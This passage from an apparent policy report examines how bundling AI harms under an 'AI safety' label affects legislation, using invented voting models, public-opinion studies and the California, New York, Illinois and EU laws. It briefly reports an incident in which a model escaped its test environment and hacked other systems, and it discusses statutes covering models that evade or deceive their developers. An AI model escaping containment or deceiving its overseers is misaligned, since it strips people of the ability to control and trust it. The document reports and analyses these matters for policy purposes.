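The drafters of a package that covers several harms have to satisfy the people who care about each harm and overcome the people who object to each measure. They may start with the best policy instrument for each harm, find that every one has determined opponents, and settle on a single instrument that nobody strongly opposes. Disclosure is a likely choice because it can apply to almost any AI system, costs the government little and doesn't prohibit anything.

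Signé, citing Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis, reports that a proposal is more likely to succeed if it is technically feasible, affordable and in line with prevailing values, and if it faces little organised opposition. A policy can meet all of these conditions without reducing the harm it is meant to address.

The states that Jacobson and colleagues studied fit this pattern in part. Legislators from both parties agreed early on "soft" measures, and disputes grew when stronger ones came up. But the survey also found bipartisan support for some kinds of regulation that one would expect to be controversial. Many of the early state measures concerned AI in a single field, such as insurance pricing, so legislators can settle on mild measures without bundling. Companies often prefer disclosure to a ban, however many harms a law covers.

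Comparing packages with single-harm laws would help separate these explanations. If laws that deal only with deepfakes rely on disclosure as often as broad AI acts do, bundling does not explain that reliance. Dilution may also be temporary. Advocates sometimes deliberately break a reform into small steps, a method political scientists call "salami tactics", and a disclosure duty may be the first step toward something stronger. Dilution would then appear in the first version of a law and fade in later ones.

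### Spillover

Spillover occurs when one harm under the label becomes a party issue and legislators who have no opinion about the other harms take their cue from colleagues who oppose the label. Baumgartner and Jones name this kind of imitation as one of the two main causes of sudden political change, because each person who joins in makes it easier for the next. The person who warned Semafor about "woke AI" in 2024 feared such an effect.

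Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a reflexive partisan reaction: how people define the problem, which policy instrument they propose, who speaks for it, and which policy field it belongs to. A shared label can carry all four over from one harm to another. A bill on bioweapons tests might attract hostility because its sponsors also support speech rules, or because it gives power to an agency that handles misinformation.

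The clearest evidence that a shared label affects policy would be a measure that lost votes after the label became controversial, even though its text had not changed. If legislators who fought content rules kept voting for frontier-model rules under the same label, the controversy would have spread little from one to the other. Researchers can test for the effect among the public with framing experiments that change only the words used to describe a policy.

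A legislator may also vote against a good measure without disliking its label, because it is in the same bill as a bad one. Weighing the measures together can help a bill pass or cause it to fail.

### A vote among three blocs

A hypothetical legislature has three equal blocs, any two of which make a majority. It considers misinformation rules, limits on autonomous weapons and a licence for frontier developers. Each bloc votes for whatever leaves it better off. The numbers are invented and represent how much each bloc gains or loses.

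| Case A | Misinformation rules | Weapons limits | Frontier licence | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Bloc 2 | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Bloc 3 | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Result | Fails 1–2 | Fails 1–2 | Fails 1–2 | Passes 3–0 |

Case A is a numerical example of the coalition route. Each bloc cares a lot about one harm and finds the other measures a minor nuisance. No measure can pass alone, but the package passes unanimously. The blocs could get the same result by trading votes on separate bills, but the bloc that got its measure first might break its promise. A single bill avoids this risk because all the measures pass together.

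| Case B | Misinformation rules | Weapons limits | Frontier licence | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Bloc 2 | −4 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Bloc 3 | +1 | −4 | +1 | −2 |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 3–0 | Fails 1–2 |

In Case B, each measure passes on its own, but the package fails because bloc 2 strongly opposes the misinformation rules and bloc 3 strongly opposes the weapons limits. The frontier licence fails too, even though all three blocs want it.

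Bundling can therefore either help or block adoption, depending mostly on how strongly the opponents feel. In separate votes, each bloc has one vote on a measure, however strongly it feels. In a vote on a package, each bloc adds up its gains and losses, so one strong dislike can outweigh several mild preferences. Bloc 2 opposes the package in Case B because its loss of 4 exceeds the 2 it gains from the other measures. If blocs 2 and 3 each lost only 1, the package would pass unanimously.

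Case A is just as sensitive. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) uses an almost identical example with education, gun control and taxes. Each voter gains 3 from one policy and loses 2 from each of the others. Each policy again fails alone, but the full package now leaves every voter 1 worse off and fails unanimously. A bill combining any two of the policies passes 2–1.

With three blocs and three measures, neither reversal can happen if every bloc cares equally about every measure. For three popular measures to fail as a package, at least two blocs would each have to dislike two or more of them, for a total of at least four dislikes. But a measure that passes alone has at most one bloc against it, so three such measures can have at most three dislikes. Counting likes in the same way rules out Case A. With more voters and measures, a package can fail even if most of its measures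 would pass alone and all have equal weight. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, give an example with seven voters and nine equally weighted measures. Seven of the measures would pass alone by four votes to three, but every voter likes four measures and dislikes five, so the package fails unanimously.

Case B also shows which measure is likely to be weakened. Suppose, as Câmara and Eguia do, that a measure's gains and losses shrink in proportion to its strength. If the drafters cut the misinformation rules to 40% of their strength, bloc 2 loses 1.6 from them but gains 0.4 overall, so it votes for the package. The package passes 2–1 with the weapons limits and the licence intact. Weakening the weapons limits instead would win over bloc 3. On this arithmetic, the drafters need to win over only one hostile bloc,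 so they can weaken only the measure it opposes. The harm that measure addresses then gets the weaker rules.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the bill is called. The label matters if it leads drafters to put the measures together, or if it changes how much each bloc gains or loses from them. Suppose blocs 2 and 3 come to associate the frontier licence with the measures they hate, and their gain of 1 from it becomes a loss of 1. The licence then fails 1–2 even as a separate bill, so splitting a package only solves the problem of measures being put together.

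Much also depends on who chooses what goes into the package. Jones and colleagues simulated random packages and found that on average they did voters slightly more good than harm. They concluded that packages may rarely produce results against the majority's wishes by accident, but that someone can easily design one that does. Splitting the policies into separate bills doesn't prevent this either. Câmara and Eguia give an example in which a proposer cuts each policy in half and puts the halves into three bills. Each bill passes 2–1, and together they produce a result that all three voters would have rejected as a single bill.

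These models assume that the measures do not affect one another, which is doubtful where two harms share a remedy. They also assume that voters know what they stand to gain or lose, which few legislators can know about a superintelligence. Even so, the models suggest that it is worth asking why someone wants an AI bill to be comprehensive. In Case B, an opponent of the frontier licence could defeat it by insisting that the bill, to be complete, must also deal with misinformation and weapons.

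## Do people see AI harms as one problem or several?

In the invented legislature, each bloc's preferences were fixed before the vote. A shared label could change those preferences if people's worry or resentment about one AI harm carries over to another. Surveys and experiments since 2024 suggest that most people distinguish between the harms, although their general attitude toward AI affects how they see all of them.

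### Extinction and present harms

Civil society groups at Bletchley feared that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

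Participants read five headlines with short lead texts, all on one subject. Depending on the group, this was AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the damage it does now, or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the tone the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

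Factor analysis, which finds answers that rise and fall together, sorted the answers into two groups, one about existential risks and one about immediate risks. People therefore have two distinct worries about AI, though the same person can have both. In the June experiment, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones and AI as less capable of causing them, but they expected about the same impact if either happened.

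The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading none. The figures in brackets are p-values, roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would pass the usual cut-off of 0.05 by luck, so the p-values are corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
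|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

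People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become less worried about present harms. In February they became slightly more worried, so worry about one harm may increase worry about another, but the June effect was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

The only sign of distraction came in May, when readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in June. The June experiment was larger, which is a good reason to trust it more. But its participants were all American and rated every statement, whereas half the May participants were British and each person rated one statement from each category. A small distraction effect among British readers remains possible.

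These experiments bear only partly on the attention route, by which one AI harm might crowd out another on the public agenda. A participant can rate both misinformation and extinction nine out of ten, while a committee with time for only one has to choose between them. Nobody in the experiments read about both kinds of harm under one name, so the results cannot show what a shared label does. The May experiment also asked about support for AI policies, but the article reports no result for that question.

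### Fear of AI and support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers autonomous weapons, which Hoes and Gilardi did not ask about. In January 2026, 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units with no human involved. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and as humans had less say in them. The fully automatic system was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain (3.89).

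With other attitudes held constant, people who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived AI risk went with 0.10 points more support, so moving from one end of the scale to the other corresponds to only about 0.6 points. The same move on the scale of perceived benefits corresponds to 2.7 points. Hawkish views on the use of force were also more strongly associated with support than fear of AI was.

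The researchers offer two explanations. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may conclude that their own country needs it while its rivals arm. Or a high risk score may only mean that someone thinks AI is important, whether its effects are good or bad. Another possible reason is that some people agree with most questionnaire statements, which would push the scores for risk and support up together. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations.

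Moral objections to lethal machines also applied narrowly. Jungherr and colleagues asked people whether they agreed, for example, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Agreement had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together, but it had a clearly negative connection, about eight times as strong, with support for the automatic system that destroys enemy units. The researchers hadn't planned this separate analysis in advance, but the result makes sense because the objections were to machines that kill.

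The scale of perceived risk averages answers about mass unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence, so it can't show whether people who fear extinction differ from people who fear manipulated elections. It does show that this general worry does not translate into opposition to armed AI. A campaign that made people more afraid of AI as a whole would not obviously increase support for limits on autonomous weapons, and might reduce it.

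American state legislators split along party lines much more over autonomous weapons than over AI in general. In a survey of 129 legislators that Jacobson and colleagues ran in 2021 and 2022, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans agreed that AI's "social and ethical risks are a major concern". The parties were also close on personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, which was the survey item closest to misinformation. On that item, 53% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. For military use of autonomous weapons, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought so. Only about 43 Democrats took part, so the percentages are imprecise, but a 36-point gap is too large to be an accident of sampling. Adding weapons to a package of AI rules that both parties liked would have introduced a partisan dispute.

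### Which harms move people to act

People can worry about a harm without acting on it, and campaigners want to know which harms get people to sign petitions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. They saw each message about three times on average, which gives a steadier ranking than asking people to score messages out of ten.

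Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last for most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The team works for advocacy and campaign organisations, including the Seismic Foundation, and argues from the start of its paper that warnings of extinction don't mobilise people. The method is sound enough that this need not have affected the ranking, but the team chose and worded the 18 messages. The ranking is also relative, so the message that people find least compelling of four might still persuade them. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a representative. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and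 thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the public thinks of "AI harms" as a category. In their June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet 57% worried about what AI would do to jobs and 60% about what it would do to relationships. The team concludes that people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less stable. If so, a worker may group losing a job to AI with other threats to jobs, and a parent may see a chatbot that harms a teenager as a problem like social media, without either having much reason to connect these harms with autonomous weapons.

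The paper draws a strategy from this that amounts to deliberate bundling. It argues that mobilising people over jobs and children will create demand for rules on AI risk in general, including catastrophe. The message test did not require participants to choose a policy, so the most important step in the strategy, from anger about jobs to support for rules on frontier models, remains untested.

The messaging firm Engagious runs dial tests, in which focus groups listen to a script and turn a dial to show what they like. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The script began with present troubles, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved to emerging and future dangers. It ended with six policies: government testing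 of AI systems, incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws, and more local say over data centres.

In the July round, people backed the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals, but not conservatives, that the danger was real. For August the firm replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious reports that many listeners were horrified and no longer thought catastrophe was far-fetched. This only loosely fits the idea that a scandal can help a wider range of proposals, because the incident was a small case of the same harm the script went on to warn about, an AI system out of control. A scandal over deepfakes might not have had the same effect.

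The focus groups were small, and everyone heard the whole script, so there was no comparison group that heard only about catastrophe. The script also shows how a campaign can mismatch harms and remedies before any law exists. It begins with jobs, children and privacy, but most of its six remedies concern frontier models and the chips that run them. Only local control over data centres clearly addresses a problem from the opening, so a listener who turned up the dial out of worry about a daughter's schooling would also have been registering support for export controls.

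### One aim, different authorities

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to asking whether people want the same rules for different AI harms. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The proposals varied in their aim (people's safety or technological innovation), maker (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international). Each participant made three choices about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

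People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for either of the proposals' other two features. This preference was about equally strong for workplaces, policing and warfare. People preferred governments to firms being in charge for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between them for workplaces. They leaned towards international rules in all three fields, most strongly for warfare.

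People seem to want the same aim for every use of AI but different institutions for different uses, which is roughly what a government would choose if it handled each harm separately. This is evidence against putting everything under one agency. It is less clearly evidence against using one name, since "safety" described the aim well enough in every field. But "strengthening people's safety against AI harms" is easy to agree with, and no proposal mentioned the trade-offs. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while Americans had no clear preference about the level at which rules should be set.

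The experiment did not cover misinformation or superintelligence. Each proposal concerned a single field, so participants could not choose between one law for all three fields and a separate law for each.

### How much depends on the wording

Pollsters can also get different answers about the same policy by changing how they describe it or what alternative they offer. The best recent examples come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. It surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 through opt-in online panels and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points.

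In the poll, support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. When the only other option was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose standards. A ban on local data centres, worded the same way both times, got 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules and 38% when it was data centres with safeguards. An official who saw only one of these figures could conclude either that voters want a ban or that they do not.

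The data centre question bundled several safeguards together. They covered the safety and security of the centre's AI systems, openness about them, extreme risks, and help for workers, such as retraining. Because people saw either all of these safeguards or none, there is no way to know whether they responded to the retraining or to the protections against extreme risks, or whether each person responded only to a favourite.

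The institute also described federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for "national-security testing" to 78%, and 71% supported mandatory "safety testing" before release.

| Share in favour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory pre-release safety testing | 72% | 72% |
| Government national-security testing | 56% | 65% |

Support was 16 points lower among Democrats and seven points lower among Republicans when the question mentioned national security, which opened a gap between the parties. The person at the 2024 advisory committee meeting had told Semafor they feared that "safety" would come to sound partisan. This result is some evidence that it had not among voters in June 2026. The comparison is rough, because the two questions also differ in other ways (only one says "mandatory") and the institute does not say it assigned the wordings at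 random.

The institute calls the differences between the parties "negligible", and on its main questions they are. On its question about coordinating with allies, the gap was only six points, 55% of Democrats to 49% of Republicans. But Fox News (2026) found a wider gap in a May poll of 1,002 voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Asked whether to coordinate with other countries or act independently, about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. When Gallup offered a choice between working with a large group of allies, with a small group, or alone, only 19% of Republicans chose alone.

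These polls conflict less than they seem to. Many Republicans probably like the idea of working with a few trusted allies and dislike being tied to everyone else, and each pollster's options let them express a different part of that view. The gap between the parties on a policy therefore depends heavily on which alternatives the poll offers. Similarly, Engagious found that its conservative groups accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". This suggests that laws may win more support if they describe each measure precisely than if they group them all under a broad heading.

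### Experiments on lawmakers

Surveys of the public, experts and business leaders are becoming regular, but studies of political elites, including the officials who write laws, remain few, according to a review of earlier work in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* describes the largest experiment on lawmakers, which was conducted in late 2021. To learn what gets a state legislator's attention, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave expert information, and a control group got only a description of the think tank. The researchers then counted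 who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that stories in emails to legislators raised engagement by 34% over the control group and expert information raised it by 28%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. Emails that presented AI as an ethical issue did as well as those that presented it as an economic one. On Twitter, however, members of Congress had not followed the public's interest in ethics. The experiment measured engagement with emails, and a legislator's office may open an email about a wrongful arrest and still do nothing about facial recognition.

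An Idaho bill shows how describing a harm differently can change legislation. In 2019 the state considered rules for software that predicts whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. As Jacobson and colleagues recount, supporters first argued that the software could let racial bias into bail decisions, and the bill required proof that such tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that there was any such bias. The sponsor then focused on a different problem, that outsiders could not inspect how the software worked. After a narrow committee vote, the sponsor's side dropped the requirement for proof but kept public access to the data, and the amended bill passed unanimously.

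The bill won the votes under its new description, but it had also lost its strongest provision, so nobody can say how many legislators responded to the description and how many to the weaker text. Jacobson and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their cases as a whole. A vague account of the problem may help pass a first law but hurt later, when officials have to carry the law out.

### A missing experiment

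Apparently nobody has yet published an experiment that randomly describes AI harms together or separately and measures which policies people then choose. Existing studies have done parts of this. Hoes and Gilardi randomised which harm people read about and measured how worried they were. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised proposals and measured people's choices, but only within one field at a time. Engagious described the harms together, but did so for every group.

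The missing experiment would have to separate the effect of the label from the effect of bundling. All participants would read the same three rules, on election deepfakes, autonomous weapons and frontier model testing. Half would see them as a single bill and half as three bills. Within each half, some would see every bill titled "AI Safety Act", and others would see plain titles that list the contents. Participants would then vote on the bills. If the label matters, support for the testing rule as a separate bill should differ between the titles "AI Safety Act" and "Frontier Model Testing Act". If only bundling matters, support should change with the number of bills but not with the title.

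Such an experiment is feasible with the public. If support is near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference would require about 1,570 people in each of the four groups, or about 6,300 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments combined.

The effect of a label would be much harder to test on legislators. If the 129 state legislators who answered the survey by Jacobson and colleagues were split into two groups, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more. An email experiment like Schiff and Schiff's reaches every office and could test two subject lines on thousands of legislators, but it would record only clicks, and a legislator may click on "AI safety" because they oppose it.

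## Which harms do AI safety laws cover?

A law applies only to what its definitions cover, whatever voters or legislators understand by "AI safety". Statutes usually open with findings or recitals, which explain why the legislature acted but are not binding. The operative text that follows contains the definitions, duties and penalties. A harm can appear in the findings but not in the duties, so only the operative text shows which harms a law can reduce.

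### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to a law firm's briefing, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most of its duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A risk counts as catastrophic if a developer could foresee that its frontier model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

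- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

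The hypothetical cases below show how the definition works. Each involves a frontier model, which SB 53 defines as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Event | Is the harm large enough? | Is the model's conduct on the list? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign uses a forged recording to give 200,000 voters the wrong polling day | No, nobody is hurt or loses property | No | No |
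| A campaign uses a model to promote a false cure, and 100 people die | Yes | No | No |
| A model acting alone poses as relatives in trouble and takes $20,000 from each of 60,000 people | Yes, $1.2 billion, if it is one incident | Yes, theft by false pretence | Probably |
| A gang directs a model through an identical fraud | Yes | No, because people supervise it | No |
| Hackers direct a model to shut down hospitals, and 60 patients die | Yes | No, because people supervise it | No |

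The forged recording fails both tests. Even if California lowered the threshold from 50 victims to one, the law wouldn't cover the recording, because deceiving voters isn't on the list of conduct. Misinformation that moves markets wouldn't count either. A forged report of a bank's collapse might reduce the value of shares by billions, but the law doesn't treat that loss as damage to property.

The two frauds cost their victims the same amount, but the law covers only the one in which nobody supervised the model. This makes some sense for a law aimed at developers, since the police can pursue a gang. Still, it is unclear exactly what the law covers. A court might treat 60,000 phone calls as 60,000 incidents, each far too small for the law to cover. The definition might also cover a fraud by a gang that started the model and then ignored it.

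The hospital case shows why the findings are a poor guide to what the law covers. California's legislature wrote in them that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through both malicious use and malfunction, and gave AI-enabled hacking as an example. Read literally, the law's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful supervision, so it omits much of the malicious hacking that the findings seem to describe.

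The definition excludes most autonomous weapons. A model that attacked a crowd with drones without human supervision would meet its wording about murder, but the federal exclusion exempts lawful use by American forces, and the models that steer drones are far too small to be frontier models.

### What a developer has to do

SB 53 covers loss of control, the harm closest to misaligned superintelligence, mainly by requiring disclosure. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which matters because a dangerous system might never be released to the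 public.

Developers need only state whether and how they assess and manage these risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A company could comply by publishing a framework that allowed a great deal of danger and following it exactly. No official can stop a training run or a release. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

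The duty to report incidents fits loss of control better. Developers must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Loss of control counts if it causes a single death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, even if no one is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. The duty resembles the "adverse event" reporting that Guha and colleagues preferred to the four common instruments, and it could warn officials while there is still time to act.

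The committee lists the changes that SB 53's supporters made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the exclusions for public information and federal activity, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Organised opposition from industry was enough to weaken SB 53, even though it has no rules on misinformation, bias or jobs that could have cost it votes. Weak provisions in a broad law are therefore not by themselves evidence that bundling weakened them.

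### One template in three states

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the original text with language from California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 almost word for word, including the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, the list of conduct and the exclusions. The invented cases would therefore have the same results in New York.

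New York's duties are somewhat stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. This is in effect registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but not what its models can do. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

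Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the third state law of this kind and the first to require yearly independent audits. The act's penalties mirror New York's, and the audits begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the tests for which developers are covered as "materially identical" to those in California and New York.

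The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, sets rules for the audits. The auditor may have no financial stake in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions. These rules address the weaknesses that Guha and colleagues found in audits of hiring software, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law, including following its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass.

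California's drafters dropped mandatory audits in September 2025, and Illinois adopted them ten months later. This is some evidence that a mild first law can be a step toward a stronger one, although the stronger law came in a different state.

The three states also defined the problem in nearly the same words but gave it to different kinds of agencies. California chose an emergency services office, Illinois its emergency management and homeland security agency, and New York an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. This small comparison suggests that a problem's name alone doesn't determine which agency gets it. New York's choice probably had more to do with which department had experience supervising large companies and charging them fees.

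### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU took a broader approach. Article 1 of its AI Act, which EdLaw's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as amended in July 2026, lists prohibitions of certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules for certain systems and rules for general-purpose models. The prohibitions and high-risk requirements depend mainly on what people use a system for, the transparency rules on what it produces or how they encounter it, and the general-purpose rules on how capable a model is. Because none of these sets of rules is organised around a harm, a single harm can fall under several of them.

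Misinformation falls under all four, at least in part:

- The prohibitions include AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. According to *Chapter II*, a guide to the Act's bans, no safeguard or consent can make a banned practice lawful, and fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.
- The high-risk list includes systems meant to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, though lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027.
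- The transparency rules require makers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for art and satire.
- The most capable general-purpose models carry extra duties because of their "systemic risk", which in the Act includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

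The deepfake rule has no compute threshold, so it covers the small image and voice generators that frontier laws miss. But it covers only some misinformation. The duty to disclose does not apply to someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity, and a professional forger has no reason to obey it. The marking duty works better because it applies to the company that makes the generator, but it depends on that company obeying the law, the mark surviving, and platforms looking for it.

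The Act defines systemic risk broadly and leaves the details to other documents. For the most advanced models, the main one is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). The chapter applies to the models themselves, not to the systems people build with them. The independent experts who led the drafting, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describe the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act.

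According to CSET, the Code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to identify other systemic risks. An appendix lists types of risk to consider, and the examples include harm to democratic processes, according to an analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025). Developers must judge how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether that is acceptable, and reduce the risk if not. This goes further than SB 53, which mostly requires a developer to explain what it already does.

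California's list of conduct also includes narrower forms of weapons help, hacking and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations, which could include a model persuading thousands of voters not to vote. This category connects the EU's frontier rules to misinformation, a connection the American state laws lack.

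The table compares the operative texts as they stand in late 2026.

| Text | Misinformation | Autonomous weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only if an unsupervised model uses deception in a crime such as theft, on a huge scale | Hardly; it excludes lawful federal activity and small models | Yes, through published frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Yes, as in California, plus registration and faster incident reports |
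| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in California | Yes, as in New York, plus yearly independent audits |
| EU AI Act | Yes, through labels, a ban on some manipulation, and duties for election-influencing systems | No; it excludes military uses | Yes, through testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models |
| EU Code of Practice | In part, as "harmful manipulation" by the most capable models | No | Yes, as one of four risks that developers must always assess |

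Two of the three American laws have "safety" in their titles, and both cover a narrow set of catastrophes. The EU law covers far more harms and is called the Artificial Intelligence Act. So the state laws that use the phrase "AI safety" did not adopt, in their definitions, the broad meaning that Harris and the NAIAC favoured. A voter who heard that Illinois had passed an AI safety law might reasonably but wrongly assume that it dealt with deepfakes or biased algorithms. The texts of the laws cannot show whether the label affected the votes.

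### A bundle, or several policies in one binding?

The AI Act is an example of bundling because it covers different harms in one law. How much the bundling matters depends on which stage of the law's history one examines.

The European Parliament and the member states adopted the Act as a whole in 2024, so at that stage it was a true package. A government that wanted the bans but disliked the rules for general-purpose models had to accept or reject both, like the blocs in the invented legislature.

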